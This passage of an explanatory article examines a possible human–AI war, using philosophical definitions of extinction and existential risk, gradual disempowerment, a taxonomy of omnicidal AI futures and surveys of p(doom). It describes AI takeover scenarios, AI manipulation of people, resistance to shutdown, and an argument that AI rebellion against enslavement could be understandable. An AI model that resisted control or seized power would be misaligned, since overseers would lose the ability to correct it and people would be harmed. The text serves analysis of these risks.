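The first objection is that AI may have no inner life. Torres asks readers to imagine a world exactly like ours, where people write poetry, go to bars and support sports teams, except that nobody is conscious. Torres expects most people who hope for digital successors to agree that such a world would be worthless. So both sides can accept that replacing humans with unconscious machines would be a disaster.

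They disagree about how confident we could be that a machine was conscious. A system that has learned from human writing can describe joy or grief convincingly whether or not it feels anything, so we could not rely on its own account. Intelligence would not prove consciousness either, since a machine might solve hard problems without experiencing anything. This uncertainty is a strong reason not to replace people with machines we only guess are conscious, because nobody could correct the mistake afterwards. But it is also a reason to be careful about destroying AI systems, which might be conscious.

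An AI that exterminated people because they were in its way would be unlikely to preserve human ideals. But fighting us would not prove that AI systems had bad values. If they rebelled because people had in effect enslaved them, as Goldstein expects, they might want freedom for much the same reasons we would.

### Descent and inheritance

An heir must receive something from us and carry it on, so AI systems would not be our heirs merely because we created them. A virus that escaped from one of our laboratories would also owe its existence to us, but nobody would call it our heir. Many legal systems bar murderers from inheriting from their victims, even between parent and child, which suggests that how a successor takes over matters as well as its ancestry.

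Hanson's view is stronger if AI systems learn our languages, science and stories, because they would then inherit something real from us that a machine from another planet would lack. But an AI could know our culture without caring about it, just as a spy may know an enemy country's history better than most of its citizens do. A misaligned AI might keep our libraries only because they contained useful data. To be an heir in a sense that would comfort anyone, an AI would have to continue some of our projects because it valued them.

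### What replacement would do to the people it replaced

Torres calls it the "consensus view" that human extinction would be bad at least insofar as it caused suffering or involuntary early death. Some philosophers think nothing else about extinction is bad. Others think the permanent absence of humanity would be a further loss, for example because there would be no more art or happiness. A flourishing AI civilisation might reduce this further loss, but even a perfect one could not compensate the people who died.

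Torres points out that if an AI with the right moral status killed every member of our species, this would not count as human extinction on Greaves and MacAskill's definition, but it could still be a horrible catastrophe. It would be closer to genocide than to omnicide, the murder of everyone.

Defenders of succession can reply that it need not involve killing. David Benatar, who thinks it would be better if humans died out, distinguishes a "killing-extinction" from a "dying-extinction" and accepts only the second. If everyone freely chose to have no children, for instance, the species would disappear in about 120 years without anyone dying early. Finneron-Burns has argued that under contractualism, one theory of ethics, extinction would not be wrong if it came about without harming existing people's interests against their will.

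This reply shows that peaceful replacement could escape the objection, but a war could not. The reply is also less clear than it looks, because an AI might persuade people not to have children. Torres imagines a superintelligence that uses philosophical arguments to persuade the whole world. If the arguments were sound and people could reject them, their choice might be free. But if the AI had searched through millions of possible messages for whatever would work on each person, it would be hard to call their choice voluntary.

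### Caring for our own kind

Many people would not want AI to replace humanity even if it were conscious, kind and happier than humans. Finneron-Burns draws on the philosopher Bernard Williams to explain why this could be reasonable. We feel kinship with our own species, so it can matter to us whether humans or robots write music, even though it may not matter from the point of view of the universe.

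She also compares humanity to a forest, which lasts only if new trees replace those that die. In this comparison, the dispute about heirs is whether the forest would still be the same one if people replanted it with a different kind of tree. Someone who valued only its shade and clean air might not mind the change, but someone who loved the old oaks would.

Racists also claim to be caring for their own kind, which is a serious objection to the argument from kinship, but loyalty does not have to involve contempt. A mother can save her own child first without believing that other children matter less, though it would be wrong for her to kill them to give hers a bigger house. Similarly, kinship could justify refusing to hand the world to AI, but not exterminating harmless AI systems that might be conscious.

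The philosopher James Fanciullo (2024) argues against views on which humanity's existence has a value of its own, in addition to the welfare of future lives, because such values will inevitably conflict. Finneron-Burns gives an example of such a conflict. She is unsure whether it would be right to make living people suffer so that humanity could last longer, if preventing a climate catastrophe required that much sacrifice. But a conflict between two values doesn't show that one of them is imaginary. People can love their country, for example, without thinking that its survival justifies every sacrifice.

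### Four hard cases

The table shows whether humanity has gone extinct under each definition in four possible outcomes of a conflict. In the first, AI systems and enhanced humans fight the rest of humanity, and everyone on the losing side dies.

| Outcome | Species | Species and biological descendants | Continuity of mind or culture | Successors with what we value | Finneron-Burns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
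| Enhanced humans and AIs win | Only if the enhanced are a new species | No | No | No, if the winners keep what we value | No, if the enhanced count as human and flourish |
| Uploads survive and bodies do not | Yes | Yes | No | No, if the uploads are conscious | Yes |
| The species survives in a reserve | No | No | No, if people keep their culture | No | Depends on how they live |
| Humans die out and conscious AIs flourish | Yes | Yes | Depends on what the AIs inherit | No | Yes |

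**Enhanced humans on the AI side.** Suppose a million people with brain implants join the AI side in a war because they fear losing their implants if the humans win. Whether this is a war between humans and AIs depends on who sets that side's aims. If the enhanced humans set them and the AIs obey, it is a war among humans, as it would be if de Garis's Cyborgs fought his Terrans. If the AIs set them and the enhanced humans only help, it is a human–AI war with human collaborators. If both groups have their own aims and decide together, the war might be between two mixed alliances, since the other side would probably use AI too.

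The enhanced humans could change how researchers classified the fighting. With a name and a million human members, the AI side could meet UCDP's requirement that an organised group be one "of people". Both sides could also claim to be defending humanity, whether in its present form or its next.

If the enhanced side won, whether the winners counted as humanity under the species definition would depend on a biological detail. Brain implants do not change anyone's genes, so people who had them would still be *Homo sapiens*. People whose edited genes prevented them from having children with people without the edits might not be. Yet both groups could have the same memories, customs and allies, and the war's deaths would be the same in either case.

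An upload, a copy of a person's mind without a human body, could remember a human childhood and love the people the original loved. But if the original survived the copying, there would be two minds, and an AI that killed the original a week later would have killed someone. If a thousand people had made uploads before a war killed the other eight billion, humanity would have survived on the continuity definition, although nearly everyone had died without leaving a copy.

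The transhumanist Ben Goertzel, who doubted de Garis's forecast of war, has suggested that "legacy humans" might live on in a posthuman world. Truthdig compares them to gorillas in a zoo. A population that is too small loses the genetic diversity it needs to last. Torres reports that estimates of the minimum size range from 150 to 40,000 people, so keeping a group of 100 alive might only delay extinction.

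A larger reserve would keep the species alive indefinitely and satisfy all of the first four definitions, provided its people could keep their culture. The biological term "functionally extinct" comes closer to describing what would have gone wrong. IPBES explains that some biologists use it for a species whose numbers are so low that it no longer has any functional importance. Humans in a comfortable reserve might be healthy and numerous but have no more influence on the world's future than gorillas have now. Calling this survival would be accurate but would leave out the disempowerment, which is what most people would object to.

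**Conscious AIs after humans.** If conscious AIs replaced humans, people could agree on every fact and still disagree about how to judge the outcome. Shiller might see a world of excellent lives and think the change worthwhile. Finneron-Burns would say that humanity had ended, and that intelligent life without humans was no better than human extinction. Torres's judgment would depend on how humans died out. Torres's main view gives no reason to call the extinction bad if people chose not to have children, but if the AIs killed them, Torres would call it an atrocity, however happy the AIs became.

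The choice of definition also affects forecasts, even among people who expect the same events. Suppose two people think there is a 10 percent chance that AI will kill every member of *Homo sapiens*, and that in half of those cases the AIs will be conscious and flourish. If one counts only the species as human and the other also counts worthy successors, the first will report a 10 percent risk of human extinction and the second will report 5 percent.

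## Whether such a conflict is an existential risk

Whether a catastrophe is existential depends on its effect on humanity's whole future, and most of the people affected have not been born yet. A war with AI could therefore kill a billion people without being an existential catastrophe, and a peaceful loss of control could be one even if nobody died.

### What makes a catastrophe existential

Nick Bostrom, who introduced the concept, defined an existential risk in *Existential Risks* (2002) as one where a bad outcome would either wipe out all intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He contrasted such risks with "endurable" ones, which might affect the whole world but from which humanity could recover, such as a conventional world war or a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years. He also thought that a nuclear war between India and Pakistan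 would not be existential, although it could destroy the cities involved.

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, changed the wording slightly, to "premature extinction" and the destruction of life's potential for "desirable future development". He also described four kinds of existential catastrophe. They depend on the idea of technological maturity, which means having close to the greatest economic productivity and control over nature that anyone could achieve. A war with AI might lead to any of them:

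- **Human extinction:** Earth-originating intelligent life dies out before reaching maturity, for example because the war destroys both humans and AI.
- **Permanent stagnation:** Humanity survives but never reaches maturity, perhaps because civilisation collapses and nobody can rebuild it.
- **Flawed realisation:** Civilisation reaches maturity but can never achieve more than a small part of what it could have been worth. This could happen if the AI side won and filled the world with machines that had no conscious experience.
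- **Subsequent ruination:** Civilisation reaches maturity with good prospects and then loses them for ever, for example in a later war between superintelligent systems.

In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) defines an existential risk as one that threatens "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", whether through extinction, a collapse from which civilisation cannot recover or a dystopia with no way out. Ord excludes a new dark age, however terrible, if people would eventually emerge from it.

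Extinction risk is only one part of existential risk. Global catastrophic risk is a broader term for any risk of very serious harm across the world, including harm from which humanity would recover. A war that killed a tenth of all people would be a global catastrophe whether or not humanity recovered.

It can be hard to tell whether a loss is permanent. Suppose AI systems seized power and people overthrew them 300 years later. If only permanent losses count, the takeover would not have been an existential catastrophe, although nobody living under it could have known that. Some philosophers avoid this problem by defining an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys a large fraction of the value we could *expect* from the future. The takeover would then count if it made a good future much less likely, even if people were lucky enough to escape.

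An existential risk is also different from an existential catastrophe. When physicists prepared the first atomic test, some worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. That turned out to be physically impossible, but Bostrom says the test was still an existential risk because people did not know this at the time. By the same standard, a large war with AI would almost certainly be an existential risk, since nobody could be sure that humanity would recover. But this standard is so easy to meet that it is little help in judging how worried to be. It is more useful to ask which outcomes would be existential catastrophes, and how likely a war would make them.

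### Six ways a war could end

The table compares the two philosophers' definitions with a simpler one, under which the only existential catastrophe is the premature extinction of *Homo sapiens*.

| How the war ends | Species only | Bostrom (2013) | Ord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans win, but billions die | No | No, if civilisation recovers | No, if civilisation recovers |
| Humans win and ban advanced AI for ever | No | Yes, if the ban keeps them from technological maturity | Only if it destroys most of what humanity could achieve |
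| Neither side can win | No | Only if the stalemate ruins the future for good | Only if the stalemate ruins the future for good |
| AI wins and humans live on without power | No | Depends on what the AI does with the future | Yes, unless the AIs are moral agents who use the future well |
| Humans die out and AI leaves nothing of value | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Humans die out and AI successors flourish | Yes | No | No, if the successors are moral agents |

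Billions of deaths would not in themselves be an existential catastrophe, though it may seem callous to say so. Bostrom explains the reasoning by quoting a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and one that kills everyone. Most people think the difference between peace and the 99 percent war is the greater one. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because the survivors of the 99 percent war could have descendants for another billion years. If such a war happened today, about 80 million people would survive. It is uncertain whether they could rebuild. Bostrom expects that civilisation would eventually recover from a collapse, but he warned in 2002 that we may have used up the most accessible coal, oil and minerals.

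Whether a permanent ban on advanced AI would be an existential catastrophe depends on the definition. In Bostrom's account, a mature civilisation does not have to build superintelligence, but it must be able to develop it quickly. A ban that people could lift might therefore be harmless, whereas one that destroyed the necessary knowledge and factories for ever would cause permanent stagnation. On Ord's definition, the answer depends on how much of a good future would require advanced AI, which nobody knows. How people enforced the ban could matter more than the ban itself. After winning a war with AI, governments might want to monitor every computer on Earth, and Bostrom notes that surveillance could make a repressive regime impossible to overthrow.

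A stalemate would be an existential risk only if it never ended or ended badly. Bostrom doubts that a war between major powers would last forever, since a treaty or a conquest would probably end it. His definition of "humanity" might include both armies in a human–AI war, in which case the war would be a kind of civil war.

The species-only definition equates existential catastrophe with human extinction, so it excludes an AI victory that left people alive but powerless. This is a good reason to reject it, since people could spend the next million years in cages and that would not count as an existential catastrophe. Greaves identifies another problem with this definition in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. Humanity must die out eventually, if only because of the heat death of the universe, so only premature extinction can be the catastrophe.

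Under Bostrom's and Ord's definitions, killing everyone might not be an existential catastrophe if the AI's successors flourished, but it would still be mass murder. Conversely, Bostrom says an existential catastrophe need not be bad all things considered. The forum post *Are existential risks just about humanity?* notes that his phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life" would also cover another intelligent species that evolved on Earth long after a war had destroyed both sides. The post instead refers to humanity and its descendants.

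If the AI side killed everyone and left nothing of value, the outcome would be an existential catastrophe under all three definitions, though for different reasons. The machines might still be intelligent and technologically mature, in which case Bostrom would call the result a flawed realisation. It would be "human extinction" in his sense only if the machines died out too.

### Whether war is the danger or a route to it

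Only two of the six outcomes are existential catastrophes under every definition based only on what happens to humans, and neither requires a war. An AI could, for example, kill everyone in a surprise attack. So the war might be dangerous mainly because it makes terrible outcomes more likely.

Ord uses the term "existential risk factor" for something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely without directly causing one. He took the idea from public health, where researchers count deaths from diseases such as cancer and heart disease but also estimate how many of those deaths smoking causes. His main example is war between great powers, which could lead to nuclear war, encourage states to develop worse weapons and make it harder to cooperate against other dangers. He estimates the total existential risk over the next century at about one in six, and guesses that eliminating great-power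 war might remove as much as a tenth of it, or more than one percentage point.

The book begins with an example of how a confrontation creates such dangers. During the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962, American warships dropped small depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. Its captain, who thought war might already have begun, ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo, and the political officer agreed. The commander of the flotilla, Vasili Arkhipov, happened to be on board and refused his consent. On the other three submarines, the consent of two officers would have been enough.

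A war with AI could create many similar moments. A government that was losing might fire nuclear missiles at data centres, while an AI side could release a disease that was harmless to machines. We can separate this effect from the risk that exists anyway. Let *w* be the chance of a human–AI war, *c₁* the chance of an existential catastrophe if there is one, and *c₀* the chance if there isn't. The total risk is then

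*w* × *c₁* + (1 − *w*) × *c₀*.

Suppose the chance of a war between humans and AI systems is 5 percent, and the chance of an existential catastrophe is 40 percent with a war and 10 percent without one. The total chance of catastrophe is then 11.5 percent, of which 2 points come from futures with a war. Preventing the war would reduce the total only to 10 percent, because some of those futures would have ended in catastrophe anyway. The possibility of war therefore adds 1.5 points to the risk.

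A war could even be a sign that things were going better than they might have, because people can fight only while they have some leverage. An AI that met no resistance might just take over. If catastrophe were less likely in futures with a war than in those without one, stopping the war by surrendering could increase the total risk. Building AI with no reason to fight would be much better, because it would reduce the risk whether or not a war would otherwise have happened.

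A human–AI war could be an existential risk if it might kill everyone, and a risk factor if it made some other catastrophe more likely. But avoiding war would not be enough to make humanity safe.

### Losing control without a war

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives the most developed account of an existential catastrophe without a war. The catastrophe it describes does not require a sudden leap in AI's abilities, a conspiracy among AI systems or even an AI that disobeys its instructions.

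One argument starts from the reasons that economies and governments serve people. People influence them deliberately, through voting and boycotts for example. Less obviously, these systems also depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, and even dictators need soldiers who will follow orders, so a system that treats people badly enough will eventually stop working. If AI can do the work, pay the taxes and staff the police, this protection disappears.

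That result could come about without anyone wanting it. A company that insisted on human approval for every decision would lose business to a faster rival, and a state that relied on human soldiers might fall behind one that did not, so each would have a reason to hand a little more control to AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and are often less responsive to them.

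Fixing one part of the problem could make another part worse. If people lost their jobs, a government could tax AI companies and give everyone an income. People would then depend on the government for money, but the government would no longer depend on their taxes, so they would have little power to object if it later cut the payments.

"Gradual Disempowerment", by Kulveit and colleagues, distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people might be richer than ever but control a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they could no longer meet their basic needs, because AI systems had outbid them for land and energy or because nobody found it profitable to maintain the supply chains that keep humans alive, and this could end in extinction. Kulveit and colleagues think that even relative disempowerment would be an enormous loss of human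 potential, since people could no longer choose what to do with the world's resources.

If humans lost power but still lived comfortably, whether that was an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's and Ord's definitions would depend partly on who or what gained the power. Conscious machines might use it for something worthwhile, but Kulveit and colleagues imagine most of the economy eventually carrying out calculations that are meaningless to humans. The loss of power would also have to be permanent, which is plausible if automated police could stop any revolt, but much less so while people still run the power stations.

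One weakness of the argument is that people would have many years to notice what was happening. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose power. That seems a strong assumption, because millions of people who had lost their income could vote for restrictions, go on strike or sabotage data centres long before they became helpless. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture, which would make it harder to organise a response. They may be right about some countries, but their argument requires this to happen almost everywhere.

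Resistance could also turn a gradual loss of control into a war. An early rebellion might win back some power, in which case the violence would have helped to prevent an existential catastrophe. If people rebelled late, they would probably lose, but the war would not have caused their loss of control, which would already have happened.

### Five ways AI could kill everyone

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies the ways AI could lead to the deaths of all or almost all humans according to whether anyone intended to kill them and, if so, who. It illustrates each category with a story.

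| Who intends to kill | What happens in the story | The role of fighting |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots gain legal rights, take over most jobs and political offices, and cover farmland with solar panels | Machines crush a few violent protests, but most people starve |
| States | Countries program millions of drones to retaliate automatically when a rival crosses a line | Each retaliation triggers another until the war has killed almost everyone |
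| Institutions | Robotics companies fight their own governments, and one company releases a deadly disease while keeping the vaccine | The disease kills most people after the company fails to bargain with it |
| Individuals | People who want humanity to end rehearse an attack with AI in simulated worlds | The attack and the conflicts that follow kill most or all people |
| AI | Two AGI systems take over the internet and many of the world's robots | Supporters and opponents of the AGIs fight a world war, and the AGIs later exterminate the survivors |

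Every story includes some fighting, but large-scale violence between humans and AI systems with their own goals is important only in the last one. Even there, many of those fighting for the AIs are humans who prefer the new rulers. Winning the war gives the AGIs power, but they still need human workers, and they keep the survivors comfortable. Extinction becomes possible only after the AGIs build an economy that can run without people, and they then kill the survivors.

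The story about states illustrates how AI could cause a catastrophic war between humans without having goals of its own. The drones that fight the war follow rules that politicians gave them to look tough. Nobody is in a position to refuse, as Arkhipov was, and leaders who try to stop the escalation appear weak.

These scenarios describe what could happen, not how likely it is. The taxonomy also differs from the definitions of existential risk. It counts a war that killed "almost all" humans as omnicide, but such a war might not be existential if the survivors recovered. It also leaves out cases where humans permanently lose power but nobody dies, and cases where they go extinct through falling birth rates.

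### Counting war and AI separately

Some scenarios fit more than one of these categories. Critch and Tsimerman suggest putting each scenario in the first category it matches, in the order of the table. This prevents double counting but can hide AI's role. Suppose two states start a drone war and the AI systems in command then attack both of them. This scenario would go under "states", so anyone who looked only at the "AI" category would underestimate the danger from hostile AI.

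Other lists have no such rule. In 2002, Bostrom listed nuclear holocaust and badly programmed superintelligence as separate dangers. The first is defined by the weapon and the second by the attacker, so an AI launching the world's nuclear missiles would belong under both.

Adding up the risks on such a list can therefore exaggerate the total. Suppose nuclear weapons experts estimate a 1 percent chance that those weapons will cause an existential catastrophe, and AI experts estimate a 10 percent chance that AI will. If an AI would be responsible for half of the nuclear catastrophes, both estimates include that half a percent, so the total is 10.5 percent rather than 11.

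The total could also be too low if the nuclear experts consider only wars between governments and the AI experts consider only a superintelligence with no need for nuclear missiles. Neither group would then count a weaker AI that tricked two countries into a nuclear war. It would be clearer to record separately who starts the catastrophe, what weapon is used, and whether there is a war. Treating war as a risk factor also helps because nobody then has to choose between "war" and "AI" as the cause.

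### What surveys and forecasts measure

The best-known estimates come from an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024). Of these, 1,321 answered a question about how likely it was that progress in AI would one day wipe out humanity or leave it disempowered in a "similarly permanent and severe" way. The question set no deadline.

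The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 is older but included a separate question about extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 people remaining alive. The organizers encouraged 89 superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, and 80 experts to change one another's minds. The participants argued for months without reaching agreement.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports a forecast from Metaculus, a website where anyone can make predictions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a poll of an audience at Harvard University. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 AI models the 2023 survey question.

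| Who answered | What they estimated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment, with no deadline | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | Median 3% |
| Metaculus users, March 2026 | AI causes extinction or near-extinction by 2100 | About 3% |
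| Harvard audience, before the event | Almost the same as the 2023 survey question | Median between 40% and 60%, mean 50.5% |
| AI models, November 2026 | The same as the 2023 survey question | Median 10% |

None of these results gives a separate estimate for a war between humans and AI. A researcher who answered 5 percent in 2023 might have been imagining a war, a sudden plague or a peaceful loss of control. If a tenth of that 5 percent involved a war, the chance of an existential catastrophe with a war would be 0.5 percent. That figure would exclude wars that humanity survived, which could be much more common.

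Kauk comes closest by asking each model for the most likely cause. The models chose "rogue AI" 88 percent of the time and an "AI race" 10 percent of the time. But these categories do not separate war from other causes either. The "AI race" category included automated warfare as an example, and a rogue AI might kill people with or without a war. Kauk also warns that the models' answers probably repeat what people have written, including the results of earlier surveys, so they are not independent judgements.

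Estimates can depend heavily on how the question is asked. In the 2023 survey, other respondents estimated the chance that human *inability to control* advanced AI would cause the same outcome. Their median was 10 percent, twice the median for AI causing it by any means, including loss of control. In another survey, published in 2023, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 percent when people answered with a percentage, but about 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X". These answers are incompatible, so many of these people probably had no settled estimate.

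The Harvard audience's estimate was probably so high mainly because people who attend an event about existential risk from AI are likely to be worried about it already. The Harvard question also added a remark about AI development continuing "unimpeded", and more than two years of rapid progress separated the two surveys. The difference between the results therefore doesn't show that experts have become ten times as worried since 2023. The 5 percent figure needs updating, but AI Impacts, which ran the survey, said in its *FAQ* in October 2025 that the results of its 2024 survey were still to come. It also defended the survey's methods there and attributed some of the criticism to misunderstandings.

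Some newer forecasts cover related questions but not war itself. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a panel's forecasts of AI's overall impact on society and of when AGI would arrive, either of which could affect someone's estimate of the chance of war.

Estimates by well-known individuals vary even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures for "p(doom)", the probability of an AI disaster, that range from less than 0.01 percent for Yann LeCun to 99.9 percent for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It notes that "doom" can mean extinction, existential catastrophe or permanent disempowerment, so two people who give different numbers may not disagree. *The Economics of p(doom)* confuses two of these meanings when it gives Ord's one in six as the chance of extinction, because his figure covers all existential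 catastrophes, including those that people survive.

### Doubts about the numbers and the concept

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that such probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics. There are no past AI takeovers to count and no theory that predicts them, so they consider the estimates personal judgements that look more precise than they are.

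The surveys give them some support. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that many AI experts knew little about the main ideas in AI safety. Only about a fifth had heard of instrumental convergence, the most general argument for expecting AI systems to resist shutdown. Experts might worry more if they knew the arguments. But people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about AI safety, so it is hard to tell whether the worry or the knowledge came first.

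Bostrom replies that a risk can be serious even if nobody can measure it. If you cannot tell whether a hungry lion is in a cave, you have a good reason to stay out. This is a convincing argument for caution, but it does not support any particular estimate of the risk. It also does not help much when every option is dangerous, as would be the case if governments had to choose between attacking an AI system and leaving it alone. *The Economics of p(doom)* instead examines how much risk a society should accept in return for faster economic growth, which people can discuss without first agreeing on how large the risk is.

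Bostrom also suggests that fiction may skew our intuitions by making a war easier to imagine than a quiet extinction. Films and novels are full of heroes who fight off robot armies, because a story in which everyone suddenly dies is not entertaining.

Other critics object to the concept of existential risk itself. Ord's definition relies on humanity's potential, but humanity has the potential for genocide and mass suffering as well as for happiness, and it would be strange to regret losing the potential for the first two. The easiest solution is to count only good futures, but people then have to agree on which futures are good, which is hardest when AI might replace us. Bostrom accepts that the concept is partly a matter of values.

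The philosopher James Lenman argues that it largely doesn't matter when humanity dies out, as long as it is not too soon. On this view, a war with AI would be terrible because of what it did to the people in it, and the loss of a billion future years would add little. Bostrom cites an opposing view from the philosopher Robert Adams, who saw humanity's future as a shared project. People work on science, art and a fairer society partly in the hope that others will continue that work, so extinction would destroy something that living people care about.

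The objection to the concept of existential risk most relevant here is that it can seem to justify war. Bostrom estimates that Earth alone could support at least 10¹⁶ future human lives. If every life counts equally, a preventive war that killed a billion people would be worth fighting as long as it reduced the risk of extinction by more than one hundred-thousandth of a percentage point. A government that took this reasoning literally could excuse almost any attack on an AI project.

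Bostrom does not draw this conclusion. He calls his rule of giving priority to existential risk a "rule of thumb" and accepts that there are other moral aims. He also warns that people could use speculation about such risks to excuse "self-serving aggressive action". A war could itself increase the risk of extinction, so it would have to reduce other dangers by more than it added. Nobody could make that comparison to within a hundred-thousandth of a percentage point, when people's answers to the same question can be 5 percent or 1 in 15 million depending on the format they use.
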